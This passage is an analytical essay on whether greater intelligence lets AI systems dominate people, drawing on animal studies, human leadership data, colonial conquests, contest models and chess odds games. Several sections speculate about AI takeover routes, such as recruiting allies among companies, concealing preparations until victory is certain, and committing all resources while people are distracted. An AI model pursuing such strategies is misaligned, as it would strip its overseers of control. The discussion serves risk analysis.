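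A few companies make most of the choices about how to build AI, and everyone else has to live with those choices. These companies build AI systems to hand work over to them, which often means giving them access to money, computers and confidential information. Chimpanzees gave early humans no such help. The ability to design AI systems is a real advantage for people, but they could use it to give up control faster than chimpanzees lost it.

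### Parasites and pests

Some far less intelligent organisms do well against humans, which would be surprising if intelligence brought dominance. The malaria parasite has no brain, yet it kills hundreds of thousands of people every year. Rats thrive in cities where people have been poisoning them for centuries. Bacteria existed billions of years before humans and will very likely outlast them.

Harming or outlasting someone is different from controlling them. The malaria parasite can make people ill, but it can't stop them from hanging up mosquito nets or developing vaccines. Smallpox killed people for many centuries, but it couldn't stop them from eventually vaccinating so widely that the disease stopped spreading. The last natural case was in 1977, and the only known stocks of the virus are now in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Rats may well outlive the cities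 they live in, but they don't control how people run those cities.

Some parasites control their hosts' behaviour as well as harming them. An ant infected with the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* leaves its nest, climbs a plant, bites into it and dies there, in a good spot for the fungus to release its spores. The fungus has power over the ant in the plain sense that it determines what the ant does, so this sort of power evidently doesn't require intelligence. But the example doesn't show whether intelligence is sufficient for dominance, which is the question here.

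Malaria shows that a large lead in intelligence does not guarantee control over everything less intelligent. The parasite that causes it is a single cell, yet people have tried for a very long time to eradicate it and have not succeeded. Its numbers, rapid reproduction and evolution of drug resistance have so far made up for its lack of a mind.

This is only limited comfort for people, because they lack those advantages. A human generation takes more than twenty years, and humans are large, easy to find and dependent on farms and power stations. Even if machines left people alone because, like the rats, people were too hard to exterminate, they would still have lost control of their own affairs.

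### Clever animals and high-ranking animals

Species differ in size, diet, numbers and much else besides intelligence, so comparisons between them don't isolate the effect of intelligence. These differences are smaller within a species, so biologists can ask whether the animals that learn best also have the highest dominance rank. This tests the modest claim that more intelligence improves an agent's chances of dominance, other things being equal.

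Some studies do find a link between dominance and cognitive performance. *Group social rank is associated with performance on a spatial learning task* (Langley, van Horik and colleagues, 2018) studied 18 captive male pheasants and tested 15 of them on whether they could learn which of two tunnels led out of an arena. Higher-ranking males chose correctly more often, and this wasn't because they were keener to take part. *Characterizing innovators* found that dominant black-capped chickadees were better than subordinate ones at pulling a lever to get food. However, birds that succeeded with the lever were no more likely to succeed at a paper-ripping task, so the lever task may not have measured general ability.

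A link between test results and rank doesn't show which came first. Clever animals might rise in rank, or high rank might improve test results, for instance because dominant animals eat better and suffer fewer attacks. To find out, Langley, van Horik and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants, Phasianus colchicus*, tested 149 chicks before releasing them into the wild. They recaptured some of the males as adults, but could compare early learning with adult rank in only eight. Accuracy as a chick was not correlated with later rank. Chicks that learned faster tended to rank higher as adults, but with eight birds this could easily be due to chance.

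The results from the adults hint at an influence in the other direction, with a bird's social life affecting its test score. The researchers randomly assigned each male to live with either two or four females, apart from his rivals. Males with four females did better on the learning test. Higher-ranking males also learned faster even with no rivals present, which Langley and colleagues think may be a lasting effect of earlier aggression. Again, only eight adult males completed this part, so the evidence is thin.

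Experiments with animals suggest that social rank can affect performance on learning tasks. Langley and colleagues describe research on pairs of mice in which the one that became subordinate then did worse at spatial learning, and the more attacks a mouse received, the worse it did. But crab-eating macaques that fell in rank after moving to a new group made fewer errors, perhaps because they no longer had the stress of defending a high position. In *Low-status monkeys "play dumb" when learning in mixed social groups*, Drea and Wallen (1999) trained a colony of 55 rhesus monkeys to find food and then compared their performance in different company. The low-status monkeys played dumb in mixed groups, so a researcher who tested the colony only in those groups would have concluded that high-ranking monkeys were cleverer.

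Other studies find no clear link. *Cognitive flexibility and sociality in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)* (Gullstrand, Claidière and Fagot, 2024) analysed two years of tests in which 18 baboons had to notice that a sorting rule had changed. Rank made no significant difference, but the study was so small that it had at most about a 43 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Baboons more central in the group's social network did better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Social Dominance Status* (Varholick, Bailoo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 20 studies of male laboratory mice and found little evidence that dominant and subordinate animals differ systematically in behaviour. The reviewers could not combine the results on learning because too few studies used the same test.

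The best evidence that cognitive ability affects conflict comes from pigs, because researchers tested them before they met their rivals. Oldham, Agha and colleagues (*Cognitive and non-cognitive factors predict pigs’ positions in an aggression social network*, 2025) taught pigs where to find food, then switched the location, and later put 175 pigs into new groups. Those that had adapted to the switch were involved in more one-sided aggression. But aggression is not the same as rank, and heavier pigs were involved in more aggression too. In some species, cleverness may have little effect on rank. Langley and colleagues mention that Japanese macaques inherit their rank from their mothers.

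There is better evidence that cognitive ability helps animals survive. *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate* (Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler, 2023) reports that cognitive performance predicted survival among 198 wild grey mouse lemurs, as did body mass and a tendency to explore. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports that more innovative bird species face a lower risk of extinction and are better at colonising new places. A lemur that finds food efficiently has more power to get what it needs, but this gives it no power over other lemurs. The animal evidence therefore supports premise (2) better than premise (3). However, it covers only small gaps in ability, and a gap as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees could have effects that never appear among pheasants.

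### What a single case can support

Humans came to control chimpanzees through a large advantage in intelligence, together with accumulated culture and large numbers. We can't tell whether intelligence alone would have been enough, because we can't rerun history without the other two. The case does show that a more intelligent species can come to control a less intelligent one without intending to, and that the less intelligent species may not know it is happening.

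AI systems could have all of these advantages. They learn from human culture, and anyone with enough computers can run them in large numbers. The analogy is therefore most worrying for a large population of AI systems that share what they learn and have access to money, factories and laboratories. It gives much less reason to think that a single brilliant machine without these advantages would end up in charge.

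## Whether the most intelligent people hold the most power

Humans gained control over chimpanzees only once, but people gain power over one another all the time, so researchers can check how often the more intelligent do. Most of the studies below measure intelligence with tests of reasoning ability. They measure power by leadership, public office or income, which all fall well short of dominance because shareholders can dismiss a chief executive and voters can remove a mayor. But if greater reasoning ability reliably brought power over others, these studies should still show it.

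### Leaders and followers

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. If both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will also rank higher on leadership about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the two traits were unrelated.

The true figure for people in general is probably higher, because some samples cover only a narrow range of ability. Similarly, height poorly predicts who scores most in a professional basketball team, because hardly any of the players are short. When Judge and colleagues corrected for this effect, known as range restriction, the correlation rose to 0.27, or about 59 times in 100.

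They also found that leadership was linked more strongly to how intelligent someone seemed to others than to that person's score on a written test. People may think someone is clever partly because that person is a leader.

Too large a lead in intelligence may even be a handicap. Fradera (2017) describes a study in which John Antonakis and colleagues tested 379 mid-level leaders at private companies in 30 mainly European countries. Their average IQ was 111, compared with 100 for the general population. Ratings of their leadership clearly declined above an IQ of 128, although the most intelligent leaders weren't more prone to harmful styles of leadership. The study built on psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's theory that people want a leader who is more intelligent than they are, but not by too much. According to Big Think's *Why highly intelligent people make the worst leaders*, the best IQ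 for leading a team of average people would be 120 to 125.

As the University of Lausanne points out, these ratings mainly reflect how effective subordinates thought their leaders were, not how well the leaders performed. Antonakis expects a very high IQ to be less of a problem in strategic jobs, where results matter more than personal relations. The sample may also exaggerate the decline, because very intelligent managers who get on well with people may already have moved up to senior posts, leaving behind those who don't. A machine that could adapt its explanations to each listener might not have this handicap.

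### Chief executives and politicians

Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where for decades the military tested the intelligence of nearly all young men. The men took the tests at about 18, before any of them ran a company or a town, so power can't have raised their scores. Studies that test adult pheasants can't rule out that a bird's dominance raised its score.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the test results of 1.3 million men with later records, which included about 26,000 chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on reasoning ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He had scored higher than 92 per cent in an interview with psychologists, which assessed traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. He was also taller than 74 per cent.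 In predicting who became a chief executive, the interview score had nearly twice the weight of the reasoning score, and a centimetre of height counted almost as much as an IQ point.

Many more men had high scores than there were large companies to run. About 5 per cent of the men, more than 60,000, had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. For every man who ran a large company, more than 100 men with a better combination than that median worked as lower-level managers. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" is a little strong, since some chief executives had below-average scores, though a smaller share than in the general population.

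*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses the same military tests to study Swedish politicians, so its figures for reasoning ability also cover only men. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, or about 10 points on the usual IQ scale, which puts them ahead of roughly 75 per cent of men. Members of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above the average, or about 13 points, which puts them ahead of roughly 80 per cent.

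Elected politicians also scored higher than their own brothers, and this gap was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. Their advantage therefore doesn't come only from growing up in a privileged family, and ability does seem to help people win office.

The ranking by ability doesn't match the ranking by power. Doctors had the highest reasoning scores of the professions compared, followed by academic economists and political scientists, who were ahead of mayors and members of parliament. The academics had some of the lowest leadership scores. Mayors scored lower than members of parliament, but Dal Bó and colleagues write that Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, because municipalities run schools, child care and care for the elderly.

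### Top earners

Income is a less direct measure of power, but researchers can use it to compare far more people. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) covers 59,000 Swedish men. Reasoning ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them. The researchers suggested family resources or luck as possible explanations (Fortune, 2023).

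The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the result may not hold for other countries or for women, and it didn't hold in Finland. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish military tests and found that average ability rose faster towards the top of the earnings scale. Nearly three in ten of the top 1 per cent of earners had the highest mark on a nine-point scale. Terviö considers several explanations, including differences in how the two countries separate wages from capital income, but calls the disagreement a mystery.

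He and two colleagues later found the same pattern in Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, which Cowen (2024) reprinted in *IQ matters more at the very top*, the top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners. Almost no top earners had very low scores, but some men with high scores earned very little, according to the longer extract on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution.

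The studies agree more on how able top earners are than on how ability rises with income. In all three countries, the average top earner is roughly one standard deviation above the average or the median in ability. About one person in six would be at least that able, and most of these people aren't rich, let alone powerful.

Large differences in pay can also have little to do with ability. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and Adams and colleagues could attribute only about a tenth of that premium to reasoning ability, personality and height together. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found that pay in finance rose sharply over several decades, although the people working there had not become more talented. They think finance workers were capturing a growing share of the industry's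 profits.

### Nations

The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that average ability matters much more to a country than individual ability matters to a person. He estimates that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 per cent higher pay for an individual, while one extra point in a country's average IQ goes with about 6 per cent higher income per person. A ten-point difference would then go with about 10 per cent more pay for an individual and nearly 80 per cent more income per person for a country.

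Jones thinks the effect is larger for countries because people benefit from the abilities of those around them. On his account, people with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate more in repeated dealings and support better economic policies. They can also make complicated products that a single mistake would ruin. Someone with a modest score therefore earns much more in a country where most people score well.

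The data on national IQ are poor. Many of the figures come from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who relied on small and unrepresentative samples and filled gaps with estimates from neighbouring countries. They put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies in 2010 and put it at about 80. Wicherts and colleagues also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. International school tests in mathematics and science provide better data, and their scores are also linked to economic growth, but they partly measure the quality of schooling.

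Prosperity might also raise test scores, through better food, health care and schools. Terviö reports that the average score of Finnish conscripts rose from 5.05, for men born in 1962, to 5.87 by the mid-1990s, when the military changed the scale. That is about 0.4 standard deviations, or six IQ points, among men born little more than a decade apart. Genes can't have changed enough in that time to explain the rise, so something about how these men grew up or took the tests must have changed. Countries that get richer for other reasons could therefore see their scores rise afterwards, and a comparison of countries at a single date can't separate this effect from any effect of intelligence on prosperity.

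Even if Jones is right about the cause, he has shown only that ability makes countries richer, which gives them power to get results rather than control over other countries. Singapore's pupils score among the highest in the world on international tests and its people are among the richest, but Singapore doesn't control Indonesia, which has more than forty times as many people. On Jones's account, a large population of capable AI systems might achieve far more together than we would predict from any one of them, but people living among them could share the gains.

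### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Conquest comes closer to dominance, because the losers often couldn't undo it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used three conquests as parallels in his essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1507 and 1515, which gave that small, distant kingdom great influence over trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system might be able to take over the world without controlling most of its resources or being vastly superior in every way.

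Historians describe the Spanish conquerors' forces as much larger than they look. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the Spanish victories mainly to disease, divisions among the local peoples and steel weapons. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, most of the soldiers on Cortés's side were local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. The Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of the city the year before, but smallpox then killed many of its people, including the new emperor. Pizarro reached the Inca Empire just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother.

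Disease didn't give the Portuguese the same advantage in India, since people there already lived with most of the diseases Europeans carried. Afonso did have ships with heavy guns, and a local commander named Timoji encouraged and helped him to attack Goa. Even so, he lost the city within months of capturing it and had to take it again.

The three cases also include only successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, another Spanish commander, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Only four people from that march are known to have returned to Spanish territory.

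There is no reason to think that the Spaniards or the Portuguese were more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the conquests can't show that greater intelligence brings dominance. They show that one group can dominate another without being more intelligent, if it has better weapons, immunity to a disease or allies with their own reasons to fight. An advantage in knowledge also helped. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's capture of the Aztec emperor Moctezuma, but Atahualpa had probably never heard of it and walked into a similar trap.

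The cases undermine the idea that people are safe because they vastly outnumber any group that might try to rule them. Numbers protected neither empire, partly because the invaders could recruit local soldiers. An AI system might likewise find companies or governments that wanted its help against their rivals, and better reasoning could help it choose allies and play them off against one another. But Tlaxcala had been in conflict with the Aztecs long before Cortés arrived, and good reasoning would not have helped him much without such a conflict to exploit.

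### From people to machines

Defenders of the argument about AI can answer nearly all of this evidence by arguing that people differ very little in intelligence compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, or between people and a superintelligence. Studies of people therefore measure the effect of small differences, which can easily matter less than a rich father or a lucky appointment. A much larger difference might outweigh both.

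A correlation between intelligence and leadership that hardly matters in a job interview could matter a great deal if the gap in intelligence were large enough. With a correlation of 0.27, someone one standard deviation above average in intelligence will be, on average, 0.27 standard deviations above average in leadership. On a rough calculation that assumes the relationship stays linear, an agent 20 standard deviations above average in intelligence would be 5.4 above average in leadership, a level reached by only about one person in 30 million.

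But nobody knows whether the line continues at much higher levels of intelligence. The tests measure few people more than three standard deviations above average, and the correction for range restriction only extends the estimate to the full range of people. Results at the upper end of that range already conflict. Ratings fell for the most intelligent managers, while ability levelled off among the top earners in Sweden but rose faster among those in Finland and Norway. It also isn't clear what 20 standard deviations above average would mean, since an IQ score ranks people against other people.

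The narrow-range objection refutes the argument that physicists don't run the world, so a superintelligence wouldn't either. But it doesn't show that a superintelligence would. If we can't extrapolate from people to machines, we can't use evidence about people to predict whether greater intelligence would give a machine a little power or a lot.

Sceptics have a better reply, which builds on Patel's point about authority and trust. Office, wealth and coalitions depend on what other people decide, and more reasoning ability doesn't obviously change their decisions. Powerful people can also hire intelligent people. A president doesn't need to understand nuclear physics as well as the government's physicists do, and the physicists' better understanding doesn't make them president. AI systems might remain in the same position as those physicists.

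This reply is weaker if an AI system also has political skill, or something like the traits that the Swedish interviews assessed. Each success can then bring resources that help with the next, as when someone uses money to gain allies. This needn't involve deception, since people might trust a system because it had given them good advice for years.

Defenders of the claim that greater intelligence implies dominance would have to show that the benefits of intelligence keep growing beyond the human range, in contests for power and not just in solving problems. Experiments between players of unequal ability can test part of this. Defenders would also have to describe a realistic way for an AI system to start with what its owners give it and gain trust, money or allies that people couldn't take back. Saying that a superintelligence would think of something isn't enough, because that assumes intelligence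 can overcome any obstacle, which is the point in dispute.

Sceptics would have to show that at least one of the things an AI system needs will stay out of its reach, however intelligent it becomes. A law that reserves public office for humans, for example, would achieve little if the officials did whatever an AI system advised. Sceptics would also need evidence that people will go on refusing to hand over power even when handing it over would be profitable or convenient. The weak correlations found in studies of people can't settle this, because none of those studies included anyone much more capable than everyone else.

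## How far greater intelligence makes up for fewer resources

An AI system that tried to get its way against people would start with very few resources of its own, because people own the computers, money and power stations. Premise (3) is that a large enough lead in the power to get results brings power over others. Whether this holds for such a system depends on how large a shortage of resources its skill could make up for.

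### Skill, resources and decisiveness

A contest success function is a formula that turns what two sides put into a contest into each side's share of the prize, or its chance of winning the whole prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies such formulas to battles, elections, lawsuits and even rivalry between siblings. With an allowance for skill, the usual version is:

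share = (kR)^m / ((kR)^m + S^m)

- R is the amount of resources the side commits, and S is the amount its rival commits.
- k is the side's advantage in skill. If k is 10, each of its soldiers, lawyers or dollars does the work of ten of the rival's.
- m is how decisive the contest is, meaning how strongly a lead in effective strength turns into a lead in results.

Hirshleifer mentions that one could adjust each side's resources for effectiveness, as k does here, but he leaves that adjustment out of his equations. The table gives the share a side wins when it is ten times as skilled as its rival.

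| Resources compared with the rival's | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| A tenth | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A hundredth | 24% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

The more skilled side is ahead if its advantage in skill is larger than its rival's advantage in resources, however decisive the contest is. A more decisive contest helps the skilled side if it is already ahead and hurts it if it is behind. As the decisiveness m grows without limit, the side with more effective strength always wins. Hirshleifer points out that Frederick Lanchester's equations for military combat assume this. So the more intelligent side wouldn't necessarily win even a completely decisive conflict between people and machines. If people had a thousand times the resources, the machines would need a skill advantage k above 1,000 to win, and nobody knows how to work out k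 for a superintelligence.

In this formula, a side with no resources gets nothing however skilled it is, because skill only multiplies the resources it has. Hirshleifer also describes a version that depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. In that version, a side that gives up without a fight still keeps something, because finding and seizing everything takes the winner some effort. In one of his examples, a side values the prize a quarter as much as its rival does. Its best choice is to submit, and it keeps about 7 per cent. He thinks the ratio version suits an open battlefield where everyone is well informed, and the difference version suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. If the difference version applies, people who lost to machines might keep something, much as gorillas have kept parts of their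 forests, but they would still have lost control.

### The paradox of power

R is what a side commits to a contest, which may be much less than what it owns. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. In his model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the fighting determines how they split it. Heley (2022), also titled *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the model equation by equation.

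Suppose one side has 70 units and the other has 30, m is 1, and each unit of productive work adds one unit to the pool. Given what the other is doing, each side does best by spending 25 units on fighting. An extra unit of fighting reduces production by the same amount and wins the same extra share whichever side spends it, so both stop at the same point. They split the pool equally, and the poorer side, which started with 30 per cent of the resources, ends up with half the income. The pool is half as big as it would have been without fighting.

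If m is 3, the poorer side puts everything it has into fighting and still gets about 36 per cent. If m is 10, it gets only about 11 per cent. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the model in the laboratory and found support for the paradox.

The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* add a term for fighting skill, so we can work out how much skill helps a poor side when its rival can respond. Suppose m is 1 and a country whose entire resources are worth 1 per cent of the prize faces a much richer one. If they are equally skilled, the poor country spends all it has and wins 10 per cent of the time. If the poor country is ten times as skilled, it wins about 32 per cent of the time. Its chance doesn't rise further because the rich country increases its spending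 from 9 to 22 per cent of the prize's value.

An AI system with few resources and a single goal might likewise commit everything to a conflict while people were busy with other things. If people noticed, they could commit more, and they would have a strong reason to if losing once meant losing for good. *Fighting Against the Odds* argues that the conclusions from single-fight models reverse when the winner gets an edge in later fights, for instance by taking over the army and police. Winning is then worth much more, and fights between very unequal sides can be long and severe. Dominance is lasting by definition, so this case is closer to the conflict that warnings about AI describe.

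### Chess with pieces missing

Chess is one of the few contests where people can measure both skill and resources. When two players are very unequal, the stronger one can give odds by starting the game without a piece. A queen is usually counted as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, so each side normally starts with 39 points besides its king.

Elo ratings measure skill, and the formula behind them is a contest success function. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91 per cent. A side with k = 10 and equal resources has the same chance of winning when m is 1.

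In 2023 the blogger titotal reported a series of games against the chess engine Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* Stockfish had an estimated rating of 3549 and titotal had a rating of about 1100, which gives titotal a roughly one in 1.3 million chance of winning a normal game. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten when it played without its queen, and won two and lost two without its bishops. With one rook missing, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to get a win. Stockfish won every game it played with one knight missing.

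The amateur, titotal, tried to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. With an extra queen, titotal started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, increasing the lead from 30 to 50 per cent and leaving Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped less than its five points suggest because a rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

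Stockfish was a poor test of how much skill can make up for, though, because nobody had trained it to play a piece down. Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, are trained to do this. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which Leela played a knight down against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player and ten extra seconds per move. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. With the same handicap, an older engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only three of 21 games against grandmasters and lost ten.

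*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes blitz matches between the chess engine Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. Each player had only a few minutes per game. Leela won 14–2 when it started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

The handicap matters more when people have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers an event with prize money in which the human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. Leela played 31 games without a rook against a field with an average rating of 2166, about the level of a strong club player or minor master. It won 18, drew eight and lost five, for a performance rating of 2321, about 600 points below its results in blitz with the same handicap. A 600-point lead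 is normally enough to score about 97 per cent of the available points, so time to think was a very valuable resource. In every game Leela lost, its opponent played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

The tournament report estimates from these results that, at classical time limits, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even against Leela without a knight. In March 2025 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the odds engines, had estimated the break-even ratings for five-minute games at about 3200 for a missing knight, 3050 for a rook and 2550 for a queen. His figures use the ratings of the chess website Lichess, where Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, was then rated 3131.

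Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead of the chess engine Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started each game without its queen, while its opponent started without one knight. Grandmasters and other titled players tried for several days and played more than 400 games at the slower of the speeds on offer. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, came out ahead, by 20–14.

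Very strong human players can also make up for a missing queen, but not nearly as well as Leela. In the forum thread *LeelaPieceOdds* (2024), Kaufman recalls that Nakamura reached a blitz rating of about 2300 on Chess.com while giving away his queen for at least a bishop or knight. In the 2026 challenge, Leela performed at about 3036 on Chess.com's scale with a slightly larger handicap.

Ordinary players can also challenge Leela online. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, sorted these games by handicap, speed and the human player's rating. He warns that the figures probably make Leela look better than it is, because people who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a harder setting, while those who keep losing play on. Many players also copy Leela's fast pace although they have more time. He suspects the engine could still improve moderately, for instance by learning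 each opponent's habits.

One person who replied to Gillen had played about 15 normal games of chess in their life, but beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. With only a queen and two rooks left, Leela had few ways to set a trap, and once some of those pieces were gone, the player could check every possible reply. Below a certain number of pieces, a player has too few choices for extra skill to help.

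### No fixed exchange rate

These results don't give us a single rate at which intelligence can replace resources, because the value of a piece depends on who is using it. In a comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master facing a much stronger opponent, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. The value is so low for young children because they often lose pieces by accident. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who played without his queen.

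The contest formula multiplies skill by resources as if they were independent, but in chess each affects how much the other is worth. If people facing a more intelligent machine have most of the resources, their advantage may be smaller than it looks if they don't know how to use them, for example because they can't tell which computers the machine is running on. It may be larger if they know enough to keep things simple, as titotal did by exchanging pieces.

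The
 drop in an engine's rating also isn't proportional to the material it gives up. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that each point of missing material lowers Leela's rating by about 70 points, so losing a queen instead of a knight would lower it by about 420 more. But the first missing knight lowers an engine's rating by far more than the 210 points this rate implies, since it turns a hopeless game for a grandmaster into a fair one.

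### Why a stronger engine can do worse

Stockfish is far better than any person at ordinary chess, yet an amateur beat it when it played without a queen. Leela could beat nearly any amateur from the same position. The results differ because the two engines choose moves based on different assumptions about their opponent.

An ordinary chess engine looks for the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as well as possible. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so its search does little to favour moves that a person would find difficult. Looking further ahead can even make it play worse. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent and varied how many positions it examined before each move. With ordinary search, Leela won 23 per cent of games when it examined 100 positions, 35 per cent at 800 and 25 per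 cent at 20,000.

Joshi's remedy was to stop the engine from modelling a more skilful opponent as it searched more deeply. His search method estimates which replies the opponent is likely to make, then freezes that estimate after a set number of looks. The engine continues to search more deeply for its own moves, but its model of the opponent still includes mistakes. With this change, Leela won 58 per cent of games when searching 800 positions and 82 per cent when searching 20,000.

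Training matters too. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, its ordinary networks played as if missing bishops were still on the board. Developers therefore had the engine play knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human players, and trained new networks on those games. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025), one developer says they used to generate 100,000 games for this and now generate 400,000 or more.

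Kaufman thinks only part of the improvement comes from exploiting human mistakes. He argues that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. The gap is one point in both cases, so he is assuming that the ratio matters more than the difference, as it does in the usual contest formula.

Still, general strength at chess was a poor guide to how well an engine would play with a piece missing. The odds versions of Leela have practised extensively at winning from bad positions against human-like opponents. An AI system trying to take control from people would have read a lot about them, but it would be attempting something it had never done. Gillen quotes a list of disadvantages people could impose on such a system, including little chance to practise against their countermeasures and no second attempt after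 being caught. But the system could practise some of the necessary skills, such as finding weaknesses in software, as part of its normal work.

### What chess leaves out

Chess has fixed rules, so neither player can invent a new piece during a game. Outside chess, people and AI systems can invent weapons, medicines and ways to make money, which probably favours the more intelligent side. But a chess player also can't switch off the opponent or decide in advance how many pieces it gets. People can do something like both to an AI system for as long as they control its computers.

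In chess, both players also see the whole board. Outside chess, much depends on what each side can hide, and titotal thinks this favours the more intelligent side. A reader of titotal's essay argues that a hostile superintelligence wouldn't let people find out there was a conflict until it was sure of winning, so they would never get to use their advantage in resources. This is a serious objection to any comparison in which both sides know from the start that they are competing. But it assumes that the system can hide every preparation it needs to make from the people who run it, including the early ones, when it is weakest. The system would also lack information, since it might not be able to tell a real opportunity from a test.

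Allies could help either side. An AI system might recruit people, as Cortés recruited the Tlaxcalans. People might get help from other AI systems, and titotal suggests that they could defeat a much more intelligent system with the help of a less intelligent one. Whether the less intelligent system would cooperate is a separate question.

We also can't tell from these differences how much a "queen" would be worth in such a conflict. titotal thinks it must be worth far more than having 30 per cent more people, since generals have won battles against much larger armies. But a system that people discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while still relying on people for electricity. titotal notes that superior thinking would be little protection against a missile heading for the building that contains its servers.

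### Games where cleverness runs out

In some games, a player of ordinary ability can prevent a far more intelligent opponent from gaining any advantage. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and most children can learn to avoid mistakes, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses each move by rolling a die will break even on average against any opponent, because the opponent cannot predict the moves.

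In both games a simple rule protects the weaker player completely. People could look for similar rules when dealing with AI systems, such as never giving one system sole control of something they can't do without. Noughts and crosses is safe because it has so few positions that people can work them all out. The world has far more possible situations, and a rule that seemed to cover them all could fail in one nobody had considered. Even in chess, where the rules are fixed, people underestimated how well an engine could play without a queen.

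The economist Dale Stahl studied whether cleverer players drive out simpler ones over time, in *Evolution of Smart_n Players* (1993). Some players in his model don't reason about their opponents and use the same strategy every time. Others work out what those players will do and choose the best response, and still cleverer ones also anticipate opponents who reason this way. Players who do well become more common. Stahl found that a simple player whose fixed strategy happens to be the right one does just as well as a clever player, so the clever players don't displace it. If thinking reduces a player's payoff, the simple player may even do better.

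The Yandruwandha's recipe for nardoo works this way, since a person can follow it safely without knowing why it is safe. Stahl's result is less reassuring for less intelligent agents when circumstances change quickly, because a fixed strategy suits only some situations and a clever opponent may be able to change the situation.

### Bargaining between unequal minds

People usually get what they want by trading rather than by defeating others, and in a trade the less skilled side can walk away. If a seller won't accept less than $60 and a buyer won't pay more than $100, they have $40 to divide between them. A brilliant buyer may get nearly all of it, but can't get the price below $60 if the seller knows what the item is worth to them and is free to refuse.

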